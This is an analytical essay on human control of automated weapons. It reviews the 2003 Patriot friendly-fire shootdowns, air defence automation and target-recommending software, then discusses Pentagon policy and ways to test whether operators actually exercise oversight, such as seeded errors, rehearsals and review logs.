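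Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove's *Lessons Learned*, an Australian Army analysis, gives three minutes from when the Tornado was classified as a missile to when it was destroyed. Both figures could be right, since the longer one includes the time until impact.

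The inquiry concluded that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry found several other contributory factors:

- **Classification.** The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just the known threat from Iraq.
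- **Communications.** The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew depended on a radio relay through a nearby battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace.
- **Identification.** The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted check that all coalition aircraft used.
- **Routing.** The procedures for returning aircraft didn't take account of where the Patriot batteries were.

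US Central Command gave a narrower explanation. It blamed the transponder for the misidentification, found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined nobody (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Both inquiries found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, so an investigation limited to that question would have found nothing to correct.

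It isn't entirely clear how the launch happened. According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, but Hawley writes that Patriot could "remain" in automatic mode after the incident, which suggests that it was in that mode before. Either way, the crew had a chance to prevent the attack but very little information that could have led them to question it. The symbol on the screen came from the system they were supposed to check, and the missing reply seemed to confirm it.

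### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. Hawley writes that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Patriot could then select a target but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile, a false track that investigators later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

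The tactical director's order caused the launch, but he didn't intend to launch. He either didn't know what would happen once the launchers were ready or forgot under pressure. The commanders had added a human step to give people more control, but it was a safeguard only if the person taking it knew that it would release the weapon. Counting this order as a human decision to attack would be a mistake, like counting a driver's accidental disengagement of Autopilot as a takeover.

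*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported a different explanation from Central Command, which concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew even knew they had hit an aircraft. If he is right, better training in telling jets from missiles might not have helped, because the crew were responding to a missile that didn't exist.

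An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, told the press that he didn't hold the young soldiers responsible.

### What people knew before the war

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an earlier study for the Army Research Laboratory, examined how the Army had reached this position. A series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers looked for technical solutions but didn't fully fix the problem, and operator training and procedures didn't cover it. Crews still believed the system wouldn't confuse aircraft with missiles.

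This resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of the programmers and the poorly trained commanders. Ding (2024) also looks beyond the operators and finds that software choices by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to the risk in four military accidents, including the 2003 shootdowns.

Hawley had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, so he may be inclined to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right. But the British inquiry also criticised the crew's training, and a Pentagon advisory panel criticised how the system operated. The evidence supports Ekelhof's view that important decisions come long before a launch. It also supports the objection to her account, because the people at the control station didn't know what others had learned from the tests.

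The advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), found that Patriot had performed well against missiles. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days. The two shootdowns therefore look very different depending on what we compare them with:

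- 2 friendly aircraft out of 41,000 sorties ≈ 1 in 20,500
- 2 friendly aircraft out of 11 engagements by US batteries ≈ 18%

The first figure is rough, since some flights never came near a battery and others passed several. Still, a tester who measured how rarely Patriot attacked friendly flights could have called it extremely reliable. An operator about to fire needed the second figure, which means that nearly one attack in five was a mistake. Because there were so many friendly aircraft and so few enemy missiles, even a very rare classification error could account for a large share of Patriot's attacks.

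The Defense Science Board thought a largely automatic system would suit a heavy missile attack, but not a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

The Army changed its training and now teaches crews to question the system's classifications. The Air Force stopped letting the batteries fire without its permission, even in self-defence. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of upgraded software, especially when operators faced new, unscripted events.

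Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports from the Navy's investigation that in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another aircraft. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems* reports that the ship had misidentified the jet as a Houthi missile and that both aviators ejected safely. The incident closely resembles what happened in 2003 with a different system, but a misidentification alone doesn't show how much the crew relied on automation.

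### Twenty-eight air defence systems

To find out whether Patriot was unusual, Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems used by at least 60 states. They also looked more closely at four systems involved in shootdowns. They conclude that automation has gradually reduced operators to a minimal but "impossibly complex" role. In their view, states have come to treat this as normal without openly agreeing to it.

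Some military systems engage targets so quickly that a person could hardly consider each one carefully. In automatic mode, several short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once.

These figures describe what the machines can do, though, not how long operators have to decide in practice. A crew may watch an aircraft for several minutes before making a decision, or never use automatic mode. Bode and Watts relied on manufacturers' publicity, official fact sheets, think-tank reports and the press, and warn that their entries are indicative, not definite. Manufacturers may exaggerate what a system can do, and neither they nor governments are likely to publish failed tests. The rules of engagement, which determine how crews may use a system, are often secret.

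Like NHTSA's crash data, these case studies cover only failures, though of different kinds. In 2020, the operators of an Iranian Tor-M1 had about ten seconds to interpret their radar data and couldn't reach their superiors before they shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. It isn't clear whether the system was in automatic mode. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after disregarding correct information from their own system, whereas the Patriot crews trusted theirs too much.

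From these cases, Bode and Watts derive three conditions that operators must meet to have meaningful control. Both Patriot shootdowns fell short of them:

| Condition | The Tornado | The F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Understand how the system chooses targets and how it can fail | The crew's training had not focused on false alarms | The tactical director didn't know, or forgot, that ready launchers would fire |
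| Understand the situation | The crew lacked a full picture of the airspace | The apparent missile was a product of interference |
| Be able to scrutinise the system's choice | The crew had about a minute and had learned to trust the system | The order to make launchers ready ended the pause meant for a second look |

The conditions apply at the point of use, but people elsewhere often determine whether an operator can meet them. A crew can't learn about a weakness if nobody gives them the test results, and they can't see the wider airspace if their communications equipment hasn't arrived. The disagreement with Ekelhof is therefore smaller than it first appears. Planners and designers exercise a lot of control, but they exercise some of it by giving operators the knowledge and time to exercise control themselves.

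Official descriptions can leave the operator's role unclear. Phalanx is an automatic gun that protects ships from missiles. In 2014, a British government minister told Parliament that a human had to authorise its release of weapons (quoted by Bode and Watts). But Watts writes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that once someone has activated its automatic mode, Phalanx can detect, track and engage missiles without immediate human supervision. Both statements could be true if "authorise" means switching that mode on. One human decision would then cover every target until someone switches the mode off.

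### Programs that recommend targets

In automatic mode, Patriot selects and attacks targets. Other military software only recommends targets, and people decide whether to attack. This software doesn't fit the description of autonomous weapons that was adopted in Geneva, because an operator has to intervene before an attack. But if the operator approves almost everything the software recommends, it may differ little from an autonomous weapon in practice.

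An April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine gives one detailed account of how long such reviews take. It describes Lavender, a program that the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the program had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man, despite knowing that the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

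At that speed, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. We don't know how many of those names were reviewed this way, or how many led to an attack.

The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The army and the officers disagree about what the system did, but their accounts of the review could both be true, because officers can finish a required independent examination in 20 seconds. The officers' testimony is evidence of what happened where they worked, though outsiders can't check who they are or how typical their experience was. The army's reply is on the record, but it mostly describes what analysts were supposed to do. Logs of how long each review took, what the analyst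 opened and how often analysts rejected a name would be much more informative than either account.

American officials have also described human checks in general terms. In February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to find targets for air strikes in the Middle East and that people checked its results at every step. Moore's statement is useful evidence that the military was using such software, but without review times or rejection rates, we can learn little from it about how carefully people checked.

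CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that carries out the strike. This would make it harder for an army to avoid scrutiny by separating the software that recommends a target from the weapon that hits it. The definition would still need to distinguish a program that ranks ten possible targets for an analyst from one that sends a target straight to a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons, which can lead to dangerous oversights when armed forces deploy them.

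### What the Pentagon asks for as proof

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that. According to Just Security, the update was still pending in late July. It could change any of the requirements described here.

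The 2023 directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over ...", and doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control". Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official and co-author of the informed-decision account, told Breaking Defense that the directive doesn't ban any particular weapon. Developers have to provide evidence, mainly through testing, training and review. The Department of Defense says senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its deployment, unless it meets a specific exemption. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision also set out how to carry out these reviews, after a period when it wasn't clear whom a developer should approach.

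Senior review could catch a problem that the people closest to a project have learned to accept. But the exemptions from review include supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery defending a base could well be exempt, even though the clearest public evidence of failed supervision comes from Patriot.

Testing and training alone wouldn't have prevented the 2003 shootdowns. Operational tests of Patriot had revealed the classification problem, and the British inquiry described the crew who shot down the Tornado as "fully trained". A reviewer would have needed to ask whether the test results had reached the crews and whether their training included friendly aircraft that looked like missiles.

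A requirement for human control can also have little effect if nobody defines it. Hawley writes that, for about 20 years, American air defence systems had been subject to a requirement for "positive human control" that was never clearly defined. In practice, officials could consider it met if there was "a warm body" at the control station. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

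Some members of Congress worry that the update will weaken safeguards. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing, fielded weapons faster or limited people's ability to exercise judgement. Senator Gallego's office (2026) published some of his questions, including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved its own rules.

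### What outsiders can check

Directive 3000.09 is public, but the test results, training records and rules of engagement for a particular weapon usually aren't. Outsiders therefore can't tell what "appropriate" human judgement meant in practice, such as whether an operator studied a map for ten minutes or looked at a symbol for ten seconds.

Even for the Patriot shootdowns, which are unusually well documented, only part of the evidence is public. The Defense Science Board published a short summary of its findings but classified the full report. The Army's inquiry is also classified, although Hawley quotes its judgement that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Ricks reported that Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18. Secrecy can protect soldiers by keeping an enemy from learning a weapon's weaknesses, but it also keeps that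 information from people who might demand a repair.

Secrecy also affects which mistakes we know about. After the Tornado crash, British investigators had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, and the victims' air force, an ally, could insist on an explanation. If an analyst wrongly approves a recommended target after 20 seconds, the victim's family may be unable to learn that a program was involved, and the army that made the mistake may hold the only record of the review.

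## Tests and records that would show control was exercised

Even if an army opened its review records, they might contain little more than a list of approvals. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a human rights commission of the US Congress in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports her point that the person making the final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Good evidence of control would have to differ from the record an inattentive operator would leave.

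### Why approval rates mislead

Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations a day, and 980 of them are right. One operator rejects exactly the 20 errors. Another pays no attention and rejects 20 recommendations at random. Both approve 98 per cent of the recommendations, but the second operator catches only 0.4 errors a day on average, and on about two days in three she catches none.

If a tester secretly adds 50 errors, the perfect checker rejects all 50, while the random rejecter, who still rejects 2 per cent of everything, catches about one.

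Workload can also show that an operator didn't have time to review carefully. An operator who does 1,000 reviews in an eight-hour shift has at most 28.8 seconds for each. If comparing an image with a map takes two minutes, the operator can do it at most 240 times in a shift, so an army that reports 1,000 careful reviews must be wrong about most of them. Having enough time doesn't show that the reviews were careful, because the operator may not have used it.

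### What a demonstration has to show

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance with Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. That article requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that the system has a stop button and that staff took a training course. An empirical test would have people supervise the system for a set time and measure whether they notice and correct bad outputs. The checklist is cheap, but it shows only that control is available, so an empirical test is needed to observe whether people exercise it.

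Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe what such a test should look for. A supervisor can reliably reduce risk if she has:

- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive.
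- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do what her role requires.

Requiring fitting intentions adds to the tracking and tracing conditions, because a commander who controls an indiscriminate weapon may still protect civilians very poorly.

Others judge oversight by its results. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) says effective oversight has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) looks for less frequent and less severe harm. Most people want this from oversight, but harm may also fall because the software improved. A convincing demonstration of control therefore has to connect the better outcome to something a person noticed, understood and did.

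### Changing one fact

Tracking concerns what would happen in other circumstances, so a tester has to create some of them. Suppose a program recommends an attack on a warehouse. The tester prepares several versions of the file, each with one change:

- A school has opened next door.
- The commander has put the whole street off limits.
- The warehouse roof is red instead of grey.

The attack should stop because of the school or the new order, but not because of the colour of the roof. The test includes an irrelevant change because a system that reacts to everything isn't responding to reasons. In *CARE-Drive*, for instance, the length of the explanation affected the model's choice more than any fact about the traffic did.

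The tester also has to record whether the program or the operator changed the decision. If the program withdraws its recommendation when the school appears, the operator has nothing to correct. To test her, the tester can leave the recommendation on the screen and add the school only to the map. An operator who sees both versions in one morning will guess the purpose, so it is better to show them to different operators. If 18 of 20 operators approve the original file and only 3 of 20 others approve the one with the school, the school clearly influenced the group, but the result can't show that any particular operator would have noticed it.

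A manufacturer that knows the test in advance can make its software react to the label "school" and little else. Independent testers should therefore choose the facts used in the test, keep them secret and include some that no database lists, such as a nursery in a private house.

The main drawback is the number of scenes needed, since ten facts that may each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations. Changing one fact at a time needs only 11 scenes, but it misses facts that matter only together, such as an office block next door and the time its staff arrive.

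Someone also has to decide the right answers before the test. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) points out that people can be tested on detecting unfairness only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. The same problem applies to proportionality in an attack. A test can show whether a crew responds to the school, but it can't settle how much risk to the school would be too much.

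### Seeding errors

Many airports already test baggage screeners during ordinary work. Software projects pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. Under European Union rules, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected an average of 88 per cent of the projected threats.

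As with the firefighting robot, a hit rate means little without a count of unnecessary interventions. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and counting how many of the true statements people wrongly change. In a test of target recommendations, the equivalent of a true but surprising statement is a proper target that looks odd.

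Signal detection theory combines the two counts. It assumes that an operator forms an impression of how wrong a recommendation looks and rejects it if that impression passes some threshold. Her sensitivity (*d′*) is how well she distinguishes errors from proper recommendations, and her criterion (*c*) is how much evidence she needs before she rejects one:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

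*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 98 per cent becomes 2.05 and 2 per cent becomes −2.05. The table shows four invented operators who each review 50 seeded errors and 950 recommendations that experts have confirmed as proper.

| Operator | Errors rejected | Proper recommendations rejected | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
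|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 19 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Careful | 40 | 19 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Reluctant | 21 | 1 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Suspicious | 45 | 475 | 1.3 | −0.6 |

Counting only hits would rank the suspicious operator first, although she rejects half of the proper recommendations. The careful and reluctant operators are equally good at recognising errors, but the careful one lets 10 through and the reluctant one 29. More practice at reading images may not help the reluctant operator much. She may have learned that her superiors dislike rejections, and Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting a system's outputs quickly. Her threshold may also depend on the display. Benk (2026) points out that an analyst can come to need less evidence to confirm a suspect even while accuracy remains high, so operators should be tested again when the interface changes.

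Catching every error is weak evidence when there were only a few to catch. The formula also cannot be used with a perfect score, because *z* of 100 per cent is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors. Catching 5 out of 5 then counts as 5.5 out of 6, or 92 per cent, while catching 50 out of 50 counts as 99 per cent.

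Seeded errors mainly test tracking by the human part of the system. They also provide evidence that the operator has the ability tracing requires, but not that the operator accepts responsibility, since an operator could catch every error and still believe the manufacturer is responsible for any harm.

The easiest way to cheat is to recognise the seeds. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's altered images. After adjusting for how they had chosen the images, they found that 34 per cent showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8 per cent when the threat was in a bag. If the screeners caught all the unrealistic images because they looked fake, their hit rate for the others was only about 82 per cent.

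Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share in real baggage checks and cancer screening well below 1 per cent. In the example of the 1,000 recommendations, adding 50 seeds would raise the share of errors from 2 to almost 7 per cent, so operators may miss a smaller share of errors on a seeded day than on a normal one.

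Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, measured this effect in students searching for a letter T among Ls. Only 10 per cent of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all had one, and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the extra displays contained it. Operators who often see seeded schools may therefore get better at noticing schools but not ambulances.

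Seeding errors does not reliably improve detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found no gain in sensitivity over double screening. The strongest reason to seed errors is to measure performance. At 28.8 seconds each, 50 seeds take 24 minutes of an operator's shift, and experts need much longer to make them realistic.

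### Rehearsing refusal and shutdown

An operator who notices an error may still be unable to stop the system. Sterz and colleagues call controls that only seem to make a difference "pseudo-options". A rehearsal can expose pseudo-options such as a broken stop button or an objection that others ignore by default.

The tester should time the whole sequence, from when a reason to stop appears until the machine has stopped. Suppose a munition dives 20 seconds after it picks a target. On average, the crew take 8 seconds to notice a bus beside the target and 6 to decide, and the abort signal takes another 4 to have an effect. The average total is 18 seconds, which leaves a margin of only 2 seconds, so many rehearsals would end too late. The share of rehearsals in which the crew stopped the attack in time is a better measure than the average.

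A drill in which an instructor shouts "stop" tests only whether the button works and the crew can reach it. The drill also tests tracking if the crew have to notice the bus themselves. In some rehearsals, a superior should also pressure the operator to approve a target she ought to reject, because refusing an officer is harder than refusing a machine.

Rehearsals have to use the equipment in its working configuration. Before the second Patriot shootdown, a rehearsal with the battery in automatic mode could have revealed that an order to make the launchers ready would fire a missile. A classroom exercise in which the instructor only acknowledged the order would not have revealed this.

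When a crew fails, Gaube and colleagues' framework can help the tester find out why. The crew may not have received the information, or may have overlooked or misread it. They may also have understood it but lacked the authority, the skill or a workable way to intervene.

A unit can improve its rehearsal results by choosing its best crew and a quiet morning, so the assessors should choose the crew and the time. Rehearsals take equipment and people out of service, and stopping a system abruptly can be dangerous, for example when a car is on a motorway. A simulator avoids the danger but can't test the real data link, so some rehearsals need the real equipment, with no live weapon attached.

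### Questions before use

Tracing depends on what people understand, and the most direct way to find out is to ask them. Definitions are easy to memorise, so it is better to describe situations and ask what the system will do. For example, a Patriot operator could be asked what happens if a launcher becomes ready in automatic mode. Someone who guesses on 20 such questions, each with two possible answers, will get 10 right on average, so a score of 12 is weak evidence of understanding.

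The questions should also cover what the person would have to answer for and when she would be expected to intervene. At least one person has to do well on both parts. Testers should question commanders and engineers too, because an outcome may trace back to them.

Such a test takes perhaps an hour for each person, but the answers go out of date whenever the software changes. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that nobody has settled how often to repeat tests of oversight after updates or changes of staff. Coaching is the obvious way to cheat, and asking new questions each time makes coaching harder. A harder problem is that people who understand a system well can still stop paying attention later the same day.

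### Keeping a log of the review

A draft defence bill that a US Senate committee finished in June 2026 would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also require adequate monitoring data for the people in control, the Arms Control Association reports. These records would mostly describe the machine, but an investigator examining human control also needs to know what the person saw and did.

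| What to record | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|
| The recommendation, image and map exactly as displayed, and their age | Whether the school was visible to the operator |
| When each item appeared and which ones she opened | How long she had, and whether she could have compared the image with the map |
| Her decision, its time and her reason | Whether she decided before the attack, and on what grounds |
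| The orders, limits and software version in force | Which reasons the system should have followed, and whether earlier tests still apply |
| Who set the limits and approved the system | Who else may be responsible |
| What happened next | Whether her decision had any effect |

A log of this kind mainly helps with tracing and, unlike the Glass Box monitor, covers the person's review. It is more useful when combined with seeded errors. If operators who open the map catch far more seeded schools than those who don't, opening the map is probably a sign of real checking. If the two groups catch the same share, auditors should stop treating an opened map as evidence of checking.

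Operators who know that auditors count opened maps can open them without looking at them. They can also paste the same reason into every entry, and their superiors can delete awkward records. An outside body could hold a copy of the log that the unit can't alter, but an enemy could learn a lot from a stolen copy, and staff may dislike such close surveillance.

Logging also takes time away from checking. If operators spend 5 seconds typing a reason after each of 1,000 decisions, that takes 83 minutes, about a sixth of the shift. Asking for reasons only after the 20 rejections and 50 randomly chosen approvals would take about 6 minutes. The request should appear after the decision, so that operators can't save their attention for the cases that require an explanation.

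### Objections to the tests

Crews may behave differently when they know somebody is testing them. The drivers in the simulator study by George and colleagues, for example, knew to expect failures. This is mostly a reason to doubt good results, because people who miss an error even after a warning would probably miss it on an ordinary day too. Airports reduce the problem by seeding all the time, so there is no test day to prepare for.

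Auditors can also re-examine a sample of ordinary approvals. A sample of 100 from the random rejecter would contain about two errors on average, and one from the perfect checker would contain none. The random rejecter's sample would still have about a one-in-eight chance of containing no errors. The method works only if experts can later establish which recommendations were wrong.

Performance on rare events is harder to test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that she misses fewer than 1 in 100 errors, an operator must catch about 300 in a row, which takes six days at 50 planted errors a day. A commander who launches a weapon twice a year can't be tested this way without simulation. The Senate draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which would let investigators learn from many units at once, though pooled data can't show that a particular crew is competent. The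 draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office for realistic testing, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) go further in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* and doubt that people can do this job at all. They cite evidence that checking a machine's output for errors fails when the machine is highly reliable, because people become complacent and less attentive. If they are right, the tests should show it, and the organisation should change the person's job instead of asking her to concentrate harder. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares ordinary advice with an alternative in which the person and the program judge each case independently and a tiebreaker settles disagreements. This would also leave better evidence of control, because a judgement recorded before the operator sees the program's answer can't be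 a copy of it. But at two minutes per case she could judge only 240 cases a day, which would remove much of the speed that made the program attractive.

The objection to seeding errors in live weapons is correct. An airport can search a bag again after a screener misses a fake gun, but nobody can reverse an attack on a seeded target. An operator might also dismiss a real incoming missile as a test. Crews can instead review recorded missions at their usual consoles with the weapons disconnected. They will know that nobody can die, so they may perform better or worse than in combat. Testers could seed errors during real work in a program that only recommends targets, if other software removed the errors before any order reached a weapon. But a fault in that software could kill people, so recorded missions seem better.

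This testing could create a false appearance of control. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the ability to prevent it. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. Before a test begins, the organisation should therefore have to state the pass mark and what will happen if a crew or system fails. Outsiders should choose which errors to seed. The organisation could then publish the number of seeded errors, hits, false alarms and late shutdowns without revealing which errors its crews tend to miss. An inspector should be suspicious if years of testing have never led to a retrained crew, a tighter limit or the withdrawal of a system.
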